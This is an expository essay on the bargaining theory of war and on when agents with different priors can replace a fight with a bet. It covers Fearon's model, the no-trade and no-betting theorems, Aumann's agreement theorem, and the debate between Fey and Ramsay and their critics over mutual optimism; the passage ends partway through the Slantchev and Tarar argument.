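# Betting and trade as alternatives to conflict between agents with different priors

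## Why disagreement can cause a fight and also allow a bet

Two parties who want the same thing can divide it or fight over it. Fighting uses up part of what they value, so some peaceful division should leave both better off than fighting would. The bargaining theory of war studies why they sometimes fight anyway. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe it as the view that has displaced older accounts in the field's textbooks. The older accounts treated a motive as enough to explain a war, but parties with opposed interests can still settle, so a bargaining theorist must also explain what stopped them. Scholars now apply the theory to civil wars, insurgencies and terrorism, and lawyers and economists reason in much the same way about lawsuits, with trial in place of war.

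Two sides may fail to settle a dispute because each thinks it would win a fight. But people who disagree about the future can also bet on it, each expecting to gain. The subject here is when such a bet can replace the fight.

### Beliefs, information and agreements

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before it receives any private information. Its *posterior* is the set it holds after updating on what it learns. Under the usual rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls conditionalization, the agent drops every possibility the evidence excludes and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add to one again.

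Two agents can both apply Bayes' rule correctly and still disagree. Suppose one gives a new weapon a 50% chance of working and the other gives it 20%. Both then watch a successful trial, and both think such a success is four times as likely if the weapon works as if it does not. The first agent moves to 80% and the second to 50%. Their estimates are still 30 percentage points apart.

*Private information* is something one agent knows and another does not, such as a war plan. *Common knowledge* is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows it. Once a student says aloud that the instructor will be late, nobody can think that she alone knows.

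Many economists make the *common prior assumption* that all differences in belief come from differences in information. Agents with *heterogeneous priors* violate this assumption because they may still disagree after sharing everything they know. *Bargaining over bets* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2009) describes a Mets fan and a Yankees fan who read the same baseball commentary and still differ over who will win the World Series. The paper's formal version includes a test for this kind of disagreement: if two agents differ only in their priors, telling one what the other believes gives it no reason to change its mind.

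A *wager* is an agreement that transfers resources between two agents depending on how an uncertain event turns out. It is the simplest *contingent contract*, an agreement whose terms depend on a future event. For example, an optimistic entrepreneur might agree to give an investor more of the cash if the company does badly, in return for a larger claim if it does well. This is a bet on the company, even if neither party calls it one.

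### Fearon's puzzle

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) stated the puzzle about fighting in the form that later work has mostly kept. Leaders may judge that a war is worth the losses, but for Fearon that is not enough to explain it, because both sides know beforehand that fighting will bring losses, and both would gain by reaching the same final result without them. An explanation must also show why they did not agree on that result in advance.

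In his model, A and B dispute a prize of size 1. If they divide it, A receives x and B receives 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting reduces A's payoff by c and B's by d, both measured relative to the size of the prize. Their *fighting values*, the payoffs they expect from a fight, are therefore p − c for A and 1 − p − d for B.

A prefers a settlement to fighting when x is greater than p − c. B prefers one when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − d, or equivalently when x is less than p + d. Both therefore prefer a settlement when A's share is between p − c and p + d, an interval called the *bargaining range*. If the prize is $100, fighting costs each side $20 and the odds are even, each side expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives them more than $30 each.

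The width of the range is c + d, the waste that a settlement avoids, so it does not depend on p. If A grows stronger, the whole range shifts upward and A gets a better deal, but the room for agreement stays the same. This is why Lake and Wan can argue that power determines who gains more from a settlement but does not affect how likely war is.

Fearon needed three assumptions. The first is that there is some true probability that A would win, and both sides know that one exists. The second is that neither side likes gambling for its own sake (if they dislike it, the bargaining range is wider). The third is that they can divide the prize as finely as they like. This last assumption looks doubtful for something like a throne, but Fearon pointed out that side payments, taking turns or drawing lots can divide many things that seem indivisible. He noted that Mafia families have apparently used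 lotteries to allocate construction contracts. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the field, still uses essentially this model as its baseline.

### When both sides expect to win

Now suppose that A and B no longer agree on p. They dispute a resource worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, and B thinks it has a 70% chance. A therefore expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, and B expects 70 − 10 = 60. These add up to 130, so no split of the 100 can give both sides what they expect from fighting. An even split gives each side 50, which is too little for either. If A gets 70, B is left with 30, half of what it expects from fighting.

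Each side sees a bargaining range, but the two ranges don't overlap. A, who puts p at 0.8, thinks any share for A between 70 and 90 would be sensible for both sides, while B, who puts p at 0.3, thinks any share for A between 20 and 40 would be.

An onlooker can see that the fight is wasteful, since it will destroy 20 and leave 80 for the two of them, whoever wins. Fearon stresses this point, arguing that rational states know there is only one true probability and therefore know that agreements better than fighting must exist. He is right, but this doesn't help A and B much, because they can both be sure that a range of such agreements 20 wide lies somewhere between 0 and 100 and still disagree by 50 points about where it is.

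The general condition follows in two lines. Let p now stand for A's estimate of its own chance and r for B's estimate of its own. A accepts only shares above p − c, and B accepts only shares for A below 1 − r + d. Some share satisfies both when p − c is less than 1 − r + d, or, rearranged, when

p + r − 1 < c + d.

The left side is the amount by which the two estimates add up to more than one. When it is positive, this is called *mutual optimism*. The right side is the total cost of fighting to both parties. The range is empty when the left side is larger, as in the example, where it is 0.5 and the right side is 0.2.

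By this measure, mild optimism does not prevent a settlement. If A and B each gave themselves a 55% chance of winning, the excess would be 0.1, and any share for A between 45 and 55 would suit both. Higher costs can also make a settlement possible. With the original estimates, some division would suit both sides once fighting cost each of them more than 25.

Fearon's historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side about even odds if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to nearly 150 percent. Russia refused any real compromise over Korea or Manchuria, believing that the weaker party would have to settle for less.

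### Where different priors fit among the causes of war

Fearon considered three explanations for how two rational governments could hold such estimates. Emotion might bias them. Military analysts with the same facts might reach different conclusions because the world is complicated. Or each side might have private information. He accepted only the last as fully rational, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. The 1904 case fits this explanation reasonably well. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in Northeast Asia, and it knew more than Russia did about its own largely untested army.

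Private information only partly explains war, because the two sides could pool what they know and then settle. Fearon's first cause of war is therefore private information together with an incentive to misrepresent it. If claiming to be strong earned a better offer, weak states would make the same claim, and the other side would learn nothing from it. Japan could have tried to prove its strength by explaining how it planned to win, but Russia could then have prepared for that plan.

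His second cause is the *commitment problem*, in which an agreement fails because a party will later prefer to break it. This can happen even between parties who agree about everything. Suppose A is weak today, and both A and B know it will be strong tomorrow. A would promise not to use its strength to demand more, but once strong it will have reason to break that promise, so B may do better to fight now. Fearon allowed a third cause, prizes that the parties cannot divide, but found it less convincing for the reasons above.

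His list does not include heterogeneous priors. He attributed the disagreement among the analysts who read the same facts differently to bounded rationality, a limited ability to cope with a hard problem. Most later modellers have also assumed common priors. Baliga and Sjöström call this a convention in economics and cite a model by Alastair Smith and Allan Stam as a departure from it. In that model, two nations start with different beliefs about who would win a war fought to the end. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that explaining war this way is close to saying that nations fight because they like to. They asked what a difference in priors could represent if education, culture and experience all count as information. Smith and Stam (2006) rejected the criticism, and scholars still dispute whether optimism of any kind causes wars between rational states.

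"Limited ability" may often be the right label for the disagreement between A and B, but the label matters less than what would help them. If private information divides them, a settlement exists and full disclosure would reveal it. If they have a commitment problem, they can see the settlement but cannot hold each other to it. If they have different priors, they have nothing left to disclose, and even if both were honest and trusted each other completely, they would find no fixed division that both preferred to fighting.

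### The gain from a wager

A and B might find a division that depends on how an uncertain event turns out. Su's *Risk-Free Betting on Different Beliefs* gives an example from American football. Alice thinks the 49ers will win the Super Bowl with probability 5/8, and Bob thinks their opponents, the Ravens, will win with probability 3/4. Like A and B, they are jointly too optimistic. A third person offers to pay each of them $2 if their team wins, in return for $3 if it loses. Alice expects to make 12.5 cents and Bob 75 cents, so both accept. Whichever team wins, the third person pays out $2 and collects $3, making a dollar. Alice and Bob could instead bet $2.50 with each other at even odds and keep that dollar between them.

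Any difference in probabilities will do. Take an event to which A gives probability u and B gives a lower probability v, and pick a number q between the two. B agrees to pay A the sum s(1 − q) if the event happens, and A agrees to pay B the sum sq if it does not. By A's beliefs the wager is worth

u × s(1 − q) − (1 − u) × sq = s(u − q),

and by B's beliefs it is worth s(q − v). Both are positive. Together they come to s(u − v), the size of the stake times the size of the disagreement. Eliaz and Spiegler reach the same product in their model, and note that if the two could commit themselves not to tamper with the outcome, nothing in it would limit how much they wanted to bet.

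The most obvious bet for A and B, on which of them would win, gives both more reason to fight, because only a fight can settle it. Suppose A puts the probability of A winning at 0.8 and B puts it at 0.3. With q at 0.55 and s at 100, B pays A 45 if A wins, and A pays B 55 if B wins. Each expects to gain 25 from the bet, so the value of fighting rises from 70 to 95 for A and from 60 to 85 for B. To replace the fight, a wager has to depend on a *proxy event*, some event other than the fight itself, and enough of the disputed resource has to change hands on the result to satisfy both sides beforehand.

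The first of three obstacles to betting is that offering a bet reveals information. If B proposes generous odds, A should wonder what B knows. In *Don't Bet on It*, Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982) modelled two people who discuss a possible bet and learn from each other's willingness to take it. If the two share a prior, and it is common knowledge what sort of information each can have, merely discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable. Different priors can keep a bet acceptable, but both people still need to be cautious. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, Morris considered people who have both different priors and private information. Each will bet on an event or against it if the odds are favourable enough, but will do neither over a range of odds in between.

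A and B then need an event to bet on. It must happen before the fight would, and both of them must be able to see how it turned out. They must also disagree about it, and disagreeing about the fight doesn't guarantee that. Neither should be able to fix the result easily. Eliaz and Spiegler's model centers on bets that one party can manipulate, such as a player's bet on his own match.

The last obstacle is that the loser may refuse to hand over the stake. Baliga and Sjöström cite Robert Powell's point that the parties could toss a coin for an indivisible prize but may have no way to commit to respecting the result. A wager on a proxy event has the same weakness. If A loses the wager and owes most of the resource, its army is still as large as before, and unless the event has changed A's opinion of its chances, a fight is still worth 70 to it.

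## Common priors and the no-trade theorems

Two agents who share a prior will not bet with each other, however different their information is, because an offer to bet reveals something about what the other agent knows. Economists have proved several versions of this result since 1976. A and B can hope to replace their fight with a bet only if they still disagree after each has considered what the other's willingness to bet reveals.

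### Why a common prior leads to agreement

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two agents share a prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. The agents can still disagree, even when each knows the other's probability, as long as the probabilities are not common knowledge.

Fey and Ramsay give an example in which two countries, East and West, have a common prior but disagree for a while. Six situations are equally likely, and East would win a war against West only in situations 1 and 2. The true situation is 2. East has learned that the situation is 2 or 6, so it puts its chance of winning at 1/2. West has learned only that it is 2, 5 or 6, so it puts East's chance at 1/3. Neither has made a mistake. But West does not know East's estimate, because West has not ruled out situation 5, in which East would know that it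 could not win. If East now announces its estimate of 1/2, West can rule out situation 5, and its own estimate rises to 1/2 as well.

The proof of Aumann's theorem is by contradiction. Suppose it were common knowledge that East puts its chance of winning at 1/2 and West puts East's chance at 1/3. Then there would be a set of situations, M, throughout which both countries hold these estimates and know that they are in M. M divides into groups of situations that East cannot tell apart. The shared prior gives East a 1/2 chance of winning in each group, so it must give 1/2 over M as a whole. M also divides into groups that West cannot tell apart, and by the same reasoning the prior must give 1/3 over M, which contradicts the first result.

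### The dice game

Agreeing to a bet reveals information, even if neither person announces a probability. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) illustrates this with a game. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die and see only their own result. They then say simultaneously whether they want to play. If both do, the player with the higher roll gains 1 and the other loses 1, a tie pays nothing, and in every case each player pays a cost c of less than 1/6. If either declines, nobody pays or receives anything.

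The table gives Alice's expected payoff from a game, before subtracting the cost, for each of her better rolls. This payoff depends on which rolls Bob is willing to play with.

| Alice's roll | Bob plays on any roll | Bob plays on 4, 5 or 6 | Bob plays on 5 or 6 | Bob plays only on 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1/6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1/6 | −2/3 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 6 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

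If Alice ignores what Bob's agreement might mean, she treats his die as equally likely to show any number. A 4 then beats three numbers and loses to two, so her expected winnings are 1/6, just enough to cover the cost. So she plays on 4, 5 or 6, and Bob does the same.

But then Bob's agreement means that he has at least a 4. If Alice has a 4, she can tie or lose but cannot win, so she should decline, and so should Bob when he has a 4. Fey and Ramsay next remove the 5, because with the 4s gone, a player with a 5 can only tie or lose. (A 5 was already a bad bet one round earlier, since it breaks even on average against 4, 5 and 6 and still costs c.) If each player agrees only with a 6, every game is a tie for which both pay c, so neither plays, whatever they have rolled.

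Bob will no longer agree to any game Alice could win, even though her 6 is as good a roll as before. This depends on both of them following the reasoning to the end, and on each knowing that the other will. If Alice thought Bob might carelessly play on a 4, she would have a good reason to play on a 6.

### What Milgrom and Stokey proved

The dice game has a fixed prize and fixed stakes, but Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, considered trade in general. Their opening example is a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and wonders whether to speculate on it.

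They separate the facts that affect what people own and want, such as the size of the harvest, from signals that matter only as evidence about those facts, such as crop reports. Traders receive signals privately and may then propose a trade whose terms depend on the harvest. The theorem has four premises:

1. Every trader is at least weakly risk-averse, which means that nobody prefers a gamble to receiving its average value for certain.
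2. The allocation before the signals arrive is Pareto-optimal relative to trades that depend on the harvest. No such trade would make one trader better off without making another worse off.
3. The traders' beliefs are *concordant*: for each possible harvest, they agree on how likely each signal is.
4. When the trade takes place, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that every trader likes it at least as well as not trading.

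Every trader is therefore indifferent between the trade and no trade. If all of them are strictly risk-averse, the only trade that meets these conditions is the null trade.

The theorem therefore doesn't need a full common prior. *Trade and Information* (Morris 2009) distinguishes a common prior, under which traders give the same probability to every combination of harvest and signal, from concordance, which requires only an "agreed interpretation of signals". Suppose A and B also disagree about the harvest, with A giving a good one an 80% chance and B giving it 30%. Their beliefs are still concordant if both think that a favourable report comes 80% of the time before a good harvest and 20% of the time before a bad one.

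The theorem's second premise, that the existing arrangement is Pareto-optimal, holds for A and B only once they have bet on the harvest as much as they want to. Milgrom and Stokey suggest that an earlier round of trading on competitive markets could bring this about. Risk-neutral traders would keep betting until one of them stood to lose everything he had in the outcome he thought less likely than the other did. The theorem therefore rules out a further trade prompted by new private information, but not the original bet, which A and B have yet to make.

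The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the traders find a trade that suits them all, that this is common knowledge, and that one of them strictly gains. Then they all accept the trade in some set of circumstances that everyone can recognise. Before any reports arrived, they could have signed a contract to trade in those circumstances and otherwise do nothing. This contract depends on the reports as well as the harvest, but for each harvest the traders can replace the payment with its average over the possible reports. They agree on the average because their beliefs are concordant, and they like it at least as well because they are risk-averse. They would then have a contract on the harvest alone that would have helped someone and hurt nobody, which the second premise rules out.

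Milgrom and Stokey also show that the no-trade result depends on common knowledge. In their example there are five possible reports about a fact, and two people consider an even-money bet on it. The actual report is the third, which leaves the fact at even odds. The first person can tell only that the report is the third or fourth, so he thinks the fact is true with probability 2/3. The second can tell only that it is the second or third, so she thinks the fact is false with probability 2/3, and both want to bet. The first person might try to infer something from the second's acceptance, but her own information would have led her to accept after the fourth report too, so he learns nothing.

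The first person also has to consider how the second would reason. If the report was the fourth, she would know only that it was the fourth or fifth. He would have recognised the fifth and refused, so if he accepts, she should conclude that it was the fourth. That makes the fact 75% likely, so she should refuse to bet against it. If she accepts, then, the report was the third and the odds are even, and even a slight dislike of risk is enough to prevent the bet. Milton Harris called this result the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's refusal to join any club that would accept him as a member.

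### When no bet can suit everyone

Milgrom and Stokey give conditions under which people will not trade. The no-betting theorem applies to models with finitely many states in which each agent cares only about expected gain. In these models, a common prior exists if and only if there is no bet for which it is always common knowledge that everyone expects to gain. A bet here is any set of payments that add up to zero in every state.

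Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, proved this for two agents in a few lines. He defined a prior for an agent as any weighted average of the beliefs the agent might hold after receiving its information. A common prior is a probability distribution that is a prior for every agent.

Suppose first that A and B both put the chance of a good harvest at 60% and of a bad one at 40%. B pays A x after a good harvest and y after a bad one, where either may be negative. A expects to gain 0.6x + 0.4y, and B expects the same amount with the sign reversed, so they can't both expect to gain. Private information does not change this. If A expected a gain after every report it might receive, it would also expect one on average before receiving any, and the same is true of B. But because they share a prior, those two averages add up to zero, so they can't both be positive.

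For the other direction, suppose again that A and B put the chance of a good harvest at 80% and 30%, and that neither has any private information. Each then has only one possible prior, and any number between the two gives the terms of a bet. At 55%, B pays A 45 after a good harvest and A pays B 55 after a bad one, as in the earlier bet on the fight, and each expects to gain 25. With more states, each agent's possible priors form a region instead of a point on a line. If the two regions don't touch, a plane fits between them, and its coefficients are the payments.

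Now suppose A sees the harvest before the two of them bet, while B still gives a good harvest a 30% chance. A will be certain of the outcome either way, so any probability can serve as A's prior in Samet's sense, including B's 30%. A common prior therefore exists, even if A started out at 80%, and there is no longer a bet that both would accept. A would accept a bet after both a good and a bad harvest only if it paid A in both cases, and B would then be sure to lose.

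People can begin with different priors and still have beliefs that a common prior could have produced. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an example with five states. One player starts with equal probabilities for all five. The other starts with 1/6 for each of the first three and 1/4 for each of the last two. This second player then learns which of these two groups contains the true state. Either way, it ends up with the same beliefs as if it had started with equal probabilities. The players initially disagreed only about what the second player was likely to learn, and this doesn't affect any bet they make afterwards.

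Morris (2020) recounts the theorem's history in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*. He proved it in his 1991 doctoral thesis, "foolishly" attached little importance to it, and left it in an appendix when he published the work in 1994. Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle had already proved an equivalent result in 1990, though they didn't state it in terms of priors, and Yossi Feinberg later found the theorem independently. Hellman (2013) points out in *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* that it implies Aumann's theorem. If it were common knowledge that A assigns an event a probability of 80% and B assigns it 30%, it would also be common knowledge that both expect to gain from a bet at odds in between, so they could not have a common prior.

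The exact statement depends on what counts as an attractive bet. Samet required everyone to expect a strict gain. Morris required only that nobody expect a loss and that someone, in some circumstances, expect a gain. More bets meet Morris's requirement, so ruling them all out is a stronger condition, and it corresponds to a common prior that gives every possible belief of every agent some positive probability. Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, extend Morris's version to infinite models, but they show that the absence of bets in these models need not correspond to a single probability distribution, or even to a set of them. They prefer to speak of consistent beliefs rather than a common prior.

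### What changes when priors differ

Aumann's conclusion fails when the agents have different priors. A can assign a claim 80% and B can assign it 30%, and they can go on disagreeing even if each knows everything about how the other arrived at the figure. There is also a bet that both want, and they still want it when it is common knowledge that both do.

Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, argue that the classical no-trade theorem holds even without a common prior, contrary to what many economists think. On their account, speculative trade is still impossible between traders with different priors as long as it is common knowledge that they are rational. If one trader gives even a slight probability to the other being irrational, trade can become acceptable to both.

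Hellman and Pintér, citing this work, warn that "no trade" and "no betting" are not quite the same, though people often use them as synonyms. The difference may explain the apparent contradiction with the bet on the harvest. Milgrom and Stokey's proof suggests how the two can differ. If the traders have already made every bet they want, including bets that depend on signals, the proof no longer requires concordant beliefs, because any trade that everyone wanted later would have been worth agreeing to earlier, whatever their priors. So different priors give people a reason to bet once, before the news comes in, but don't automatically give them a reason to bet again every time someone learns something.

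Different priors may also fail to produce a bet because only one party knows what has happened. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, worked out which differences in belief lead to trade in different trading environments. He gave a simple example of such trade in his 2009 lecture. A market is equally likely to go up or down, and Alice receives a private hint about which. Suppose she thinks her hint is right 3/4 of the time and Bob thinks it is right 2/3 of the time. Alice predicts the market's direction. Bob pays her $24 if she is right, and she pays him $60 if she is wrong. Alice expects to gain 3/4 × 24 − 1/4 × 60 = $3, and Bob expects to gain 1/3 × 60 − 2/3 × 24 = $4. Both accept, and Alice has an incentive to predict honestly.

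If their opinions were reversed, so that Bob trusted Alice's hint more than she did, they could both expect to gain from a bet in which Alice paid Bob $24 for a correct prediction and he paid her $60 for a wrong one. But Alice would expect $4 from an honest prediction and $32 from predicting the opposite of what she believes. Bob can see this, so he would refuse the bet. The disagreement is as large as before, but Alice no longer wants to use her information truthfully. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* finds more generally that private information often impedes trade between people with different priors in the same way as it does between people who share a prior.

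A person's willingness to accept a bet also remains informative to the other party when their priors differ. Geanakoplos and Sebenius assumed shared priors when they showed that discussing a bet makes it unacceptable. *Geanakoplos and Sebenius model with noise* (Sonsino, 1998) restates the result for two risk-neutral people who both expect to gain at first and may reconsider before paying. One of them must reject the bet within some finite number of rounds. Without a shared prior, both may keep accepting, but what they infer from each other's willingness to accept can still lead one of them to reject a particular bet.

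Suppose that B privately receives the crop report described above, which is favourable 80% of the time before a good harvest and 20% of the time before a bad one. A favourable report raises B's estimate of a good harvest from 30% to about 63%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to about 10%. At the terms based on 55%, B will bet against a good harvest only after an unfavourable report. A should therefore infer from B's acceptance that the report was unfavourable, which lowers A's own estimate from 80% to 50%. The bet that seemed to be worth 25 to A is now worth −5, so A should refuse it.

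They can still make a different bet. A now puts the chance of a good harvest at 50% and B puts it at about 10%, so both gain from a bet priced at 30%, in which B pays A 70 after a good harvest and A pays B 30 after a bad one. Each then expects to make about 20. The inference has changed the price but left much of their disagreement in place. With a common prior, their new estimates would have been equal, leaving no room for any bet.

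This kind of inference is only as reliable as the other party's information. Hellman describes two traders, Anne and Bob, who share a prior over nine equally likely states. A company's shares are worth having only in states 4 and 9, and the true state is 2. Anne knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so she gives the good outcome a 1/4 chance and sells. Because of a software fault, Bob believes that the state is 4, 5 or 6, so he gives the good outcome a 1/3 chance and buys. Anne takes his purchase as evidence against states 1, 2 and 3, wrongly concludes that the state must be 4, and starts buying too.

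Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* measures how far a group's beliefs are from having a common prior and shows that this distance limits how much everyone can expect, as common knowledge, to gain from a bet of a given size. More information can reduce this distance but not increase it, so if A and B share what they know before betting, they may bet less.

### Should rational agents share a prior?

Aumann shared Harsanyi's view that differences in belief should come from differences in information. LessWrong's *Common Priors* argues informally that it would be strange if rational beliefs could depend on arbitrary features of how an agent started out. If A had been built or brought up differently, it would have B's prior and would find it just as convincing. The economist Robin Hanson's "Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes" argues that if A and B have different priors, they must also disagree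 about where those priors came from. Each presumably thinks that its own had the better source.

Modellers have a more practical reason to like the common prior assumption. Fey and Ramsay value it because a theorist who explains a war by the parties' beliefs must then also explain how those beliefs diverged and later converged. Without it, a theorist can explain any disagreement by writing it into the priors. Fey and Ramsay's point that education and experience count as information draws on Aumann, who argued in 1998 that rational people who differ only in such things have a common prior.

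Morris argued against the common prior assumption in 1995. He later summarised it as a meaningful claim about the world that does not follow from what economists traditionally mean by rationality. Rationality in their sense constrains how a person's beliefs fit together and change, but does little to constrain where they begin. Morris also thinks there is far more trade on financial markets than differences in information and ordinary needs can explain. He takes seriously the worry that anything could happen without common priors, and suggests looking to psychology for an account of where beliefs come from. He keeps the idea that people learn from each other's willingness to trade.

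Faruk Gul made a more basic objection in 1998. In most applications, there was never an early stage at which everyone had the same beliefs and nobody had learned anything, though economists often talk as though there had been. A modeller starts with what people believe now, including what they believe about each other's beliefs, and adds other possible states to represent their uncertainty. Lipman (2003) calls these other states "fictitious constructs". Gul argued that if nobody ever held the prior at such a stage, it is meaningless to say that all differences in belief come from information received since.

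The no-betting theorem seems to offer a reply, since it defines a common prior by what people believe and would accept now. But Morris points out that this definition can make the no-trade theorem empty. Under the no-trade theorem, people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that they are all willing to trade. If having a common prior just means that they cannot have such common knowledge, the theorem is true by definition. It has content only if there was a real earlier stage, or if there is some other independent reason to expect a common prior. The common prior assumption is also hard to test by asking people what they think. Morris summarizes Lipman's work as showing that the assumption implies nothing about beliefs up to any finite level, such as what A thinks B thinks A thinks.

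Smith and Stam disagreed with Fey and Ramsay about whether students of war need to assume different priors. Smith and Stam had in mind two countries that watch a new weapon used in someone else's war and draw different conclusions because they have different ideas of how the world works. Fey and Ramsay replied that a common prior allows for this. The example of East and West was part of their answer. In a second example, both countries start by giving East a 1/3 chance, East because it thinks the situation is 2, 5 or 6, and West because it thinks it is 2, 3 or 5. Both then learn that it is not 3. East's estimate stays at 1/3, while West's rises to 1/2.

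These examples show that people with a common prior can react differently to the same evidence, but the disagreement doesn't last. In the first example a single announcement ended it, and Fey and Ramsay accept that in a model with finitely many states, enough learning brings the estimates together. Smith and Stam wanted to describe countries that would still disagree after sharing what they know. The two sides dispute whether rational countries could do that, and examples built on a common prior can't settle it. Real governments may do it whether or not it is rational. For a wager, whether A and B ought to have different priors matters less than whether they still want to bet after telling each other what they know.

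### Probabilities as degrees of caring

Fey and Ramsay asked what a difference in priors could represent if it isn't a difference in information. One possible answer is that it represents a difference in values. Suppose an arrangement gives A the amount g after a good harvest and b after a bad one. A, who gives a good harvest an 80% chance, values it at

0.8g + 0.2b = ½ × 1.6g + ½ × 0.4b.

The right-hand side describes an agent who thinks the two harvests equally likely, but cares four times as much about a unit of the resource after a good harvest as after a bad one. B's 0.3g + 0.7b can also describe an agent who thinks the harvests equally likely, but who gives a unit a weight of 0.6 after a good harvest and 1.4 after a bad one. The redescribed agents rank all arrangements as before, so they make the same bets.

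They also have a common prior, yet they want to bet, which is consistent with the theorems. The no-betting theorem assumes that a unit is worth the same to an agent in every state, and that is no longer true. Milgrom and Stokey let preferences depend on the harvest, but they start from an allocation that leaves no gains from trade, and these agents have not reached one. Each agent can give up resources in states where it values them less and receive resources in states where it values them more. The bet becomes an ordinary exchange between people with different tastes, and both can gain without either being wrong. The complaint that priors are arbitrary is also much weaker here, since few people think it strange that tastes differ.

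The redescription still works when new evidence arrives, provided that both agents interpret it in the same way. A favourable crop report, four times as likely before a good harvest as before a bad one, moves A's odds from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. The redescribed agent moves from even odds to 4 to 1, but it cares four times as much about a good harvest, so its choices also follow a ratio of 16 to 1. The redescription is less plausible when the agents disagree about what the report means. If A thinks the report is reliable and B thinks it is worthless, giving them the same probabilities requires saying that A cares more about a unit of grain in worlds where the report matches the harvest. Such a preference can be stated formally, but it is hard to believe that anyone has it.

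The view that probabilities express how much an agent cares about different possible worlds also fits badly with how people argue. Suppose a government's forecasters give its army an 80% chance of winning. If the government learns that they were poorly trained, it will usually become less confident in that forecast. If the 80% had only expressed how much the government cared about the worlds in which its army wins, the forecasters' training would be irrelevant. We can't tell beliefs from degrees of caring by looking at people's choices between bets, but we often can by looking at the reasons they give for their estimates and what they accept as grounds for changing them. By that standard, most disagreements about who would win a fight are disagreements about facts.

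The redescription also doesn't make the original dispute easier to settle. Because A's two weights average to one, a fixed share of the resource is worth the same to it as before, and if A's 80% is again its chance of winning the fight, fighting is still worth 70. If A loses a bet because the harvest is bad, it still prefers keeping 55 to handing it over, however little it cared about that outcome beforehand.

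## Mutual optimism as a cause of fighting

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. A government's demands in a negotiation depend on what it thinks it could take by force, and so on its view of its army, its allies, its economy and the likely length of a war. If both governments think well of their prospects, there may be no settlement that meets both sets of demands. Donald Wittman made a similar argument in 1979 about how wars end. He pointed out that the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning need not add up to one, because they come from different sources of information. On his account, the sides keep fighting until their estimates are close enough that some settlement looks better to both than more war.

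A and B, with their estimates of 80% and 70%, fit this description. But neither author explained what happens when A notices that B is also willing to fight. If B's confidence comes from something B knows, its willingness to fight is evidence that A's chances are worse than A thought, just as the other player's willingness to play was in the dice game. Political scientists have argued since 2007 about whether both sides can remain optimistic once they take this evidence into account.

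### Fey and Ramsay's theorem

Fey and Ramsay proved that under certain conditions it cannot. Their theorem has five premises:

1. War happens only if both countries stand firm.
2. Either country can obtain a settlement instead, even if the other stands firm. The terms may depend on the facts, including facts that only one country knows, but not on which country backed down.
3. Fighting costs both countries something, while a settlement wastes nothing.
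4. The countries share a prior, and each draws every conclusion that its private information supports.
5. War is a public event, so when the two are about to fight, this is common knowledge.

Under these premises there is no equilibrium in which the countries fight. (In an equilibrium, each country's strategy is the best reply to the other's.)

The proof resembles Aumann's. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs each country 10, and collect all the situations in which they would fight. In each of these, both countries must expect at least as much from fighting as from the settlement, since either could have settled. Both also know that the true situation belongs to this collection, because war is public. We can therefore average each country's expectations over the whole collection. Both averages come from the same prior, so the two chances of winning add up to one, and the countries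 together expect 80 from fighting. Together they expect 100 from settling, so they can't both expect to do at least as well by fighting.

The countries may still begin a crisis with optimistic estimates, but the theorem rules out both remaining optimistic once each knows that the other will fight. In Fey and Ramsay's "hot line" version of the argument, if both countries knew that they were about to fight, at least one would want to call the other with a proposal that the other would accept.

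They did not think that the first two premises hold in every crisis. They wanted a setting in which only mutual optimism could cause a war, and they gave an example of what can happen without the second premise. Two evenly matched countries each choose whether to stand firm or negotiate. If both negotiate, they split the prize evenly, but if only one does, the other gets everything. When fighting costs each country less than half the prize, each does better by standing firm whatever the other does. So they fight, even though they agree about their chances of winning.

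If the theorem applies to real crises, some familiar histories need to be reconsidered. Fey and Ramsay mention the German general Moltke, who wrote before the First World War that Germany should fight Russia soon, while it could still do fairly well. That is a commitment problem, which doesn't require Germany to have been optimistic.

### Peace on whose terms?

Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, accepted Fey and Ramsay's mathematics but rejected their second premise. They illustrated the problem with two countries that hold the same beliefs. Each has an even chance of winning and would lose a quarter of the prize by fighting, so each expects a quarter of the prize from a war. The settlement on offer gives the first country 4/5 and the second 1/5. The second would rather fight, but if the first chooses to negotiate, Fey and Ramsay's premises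 require the second to accept its 1/5.

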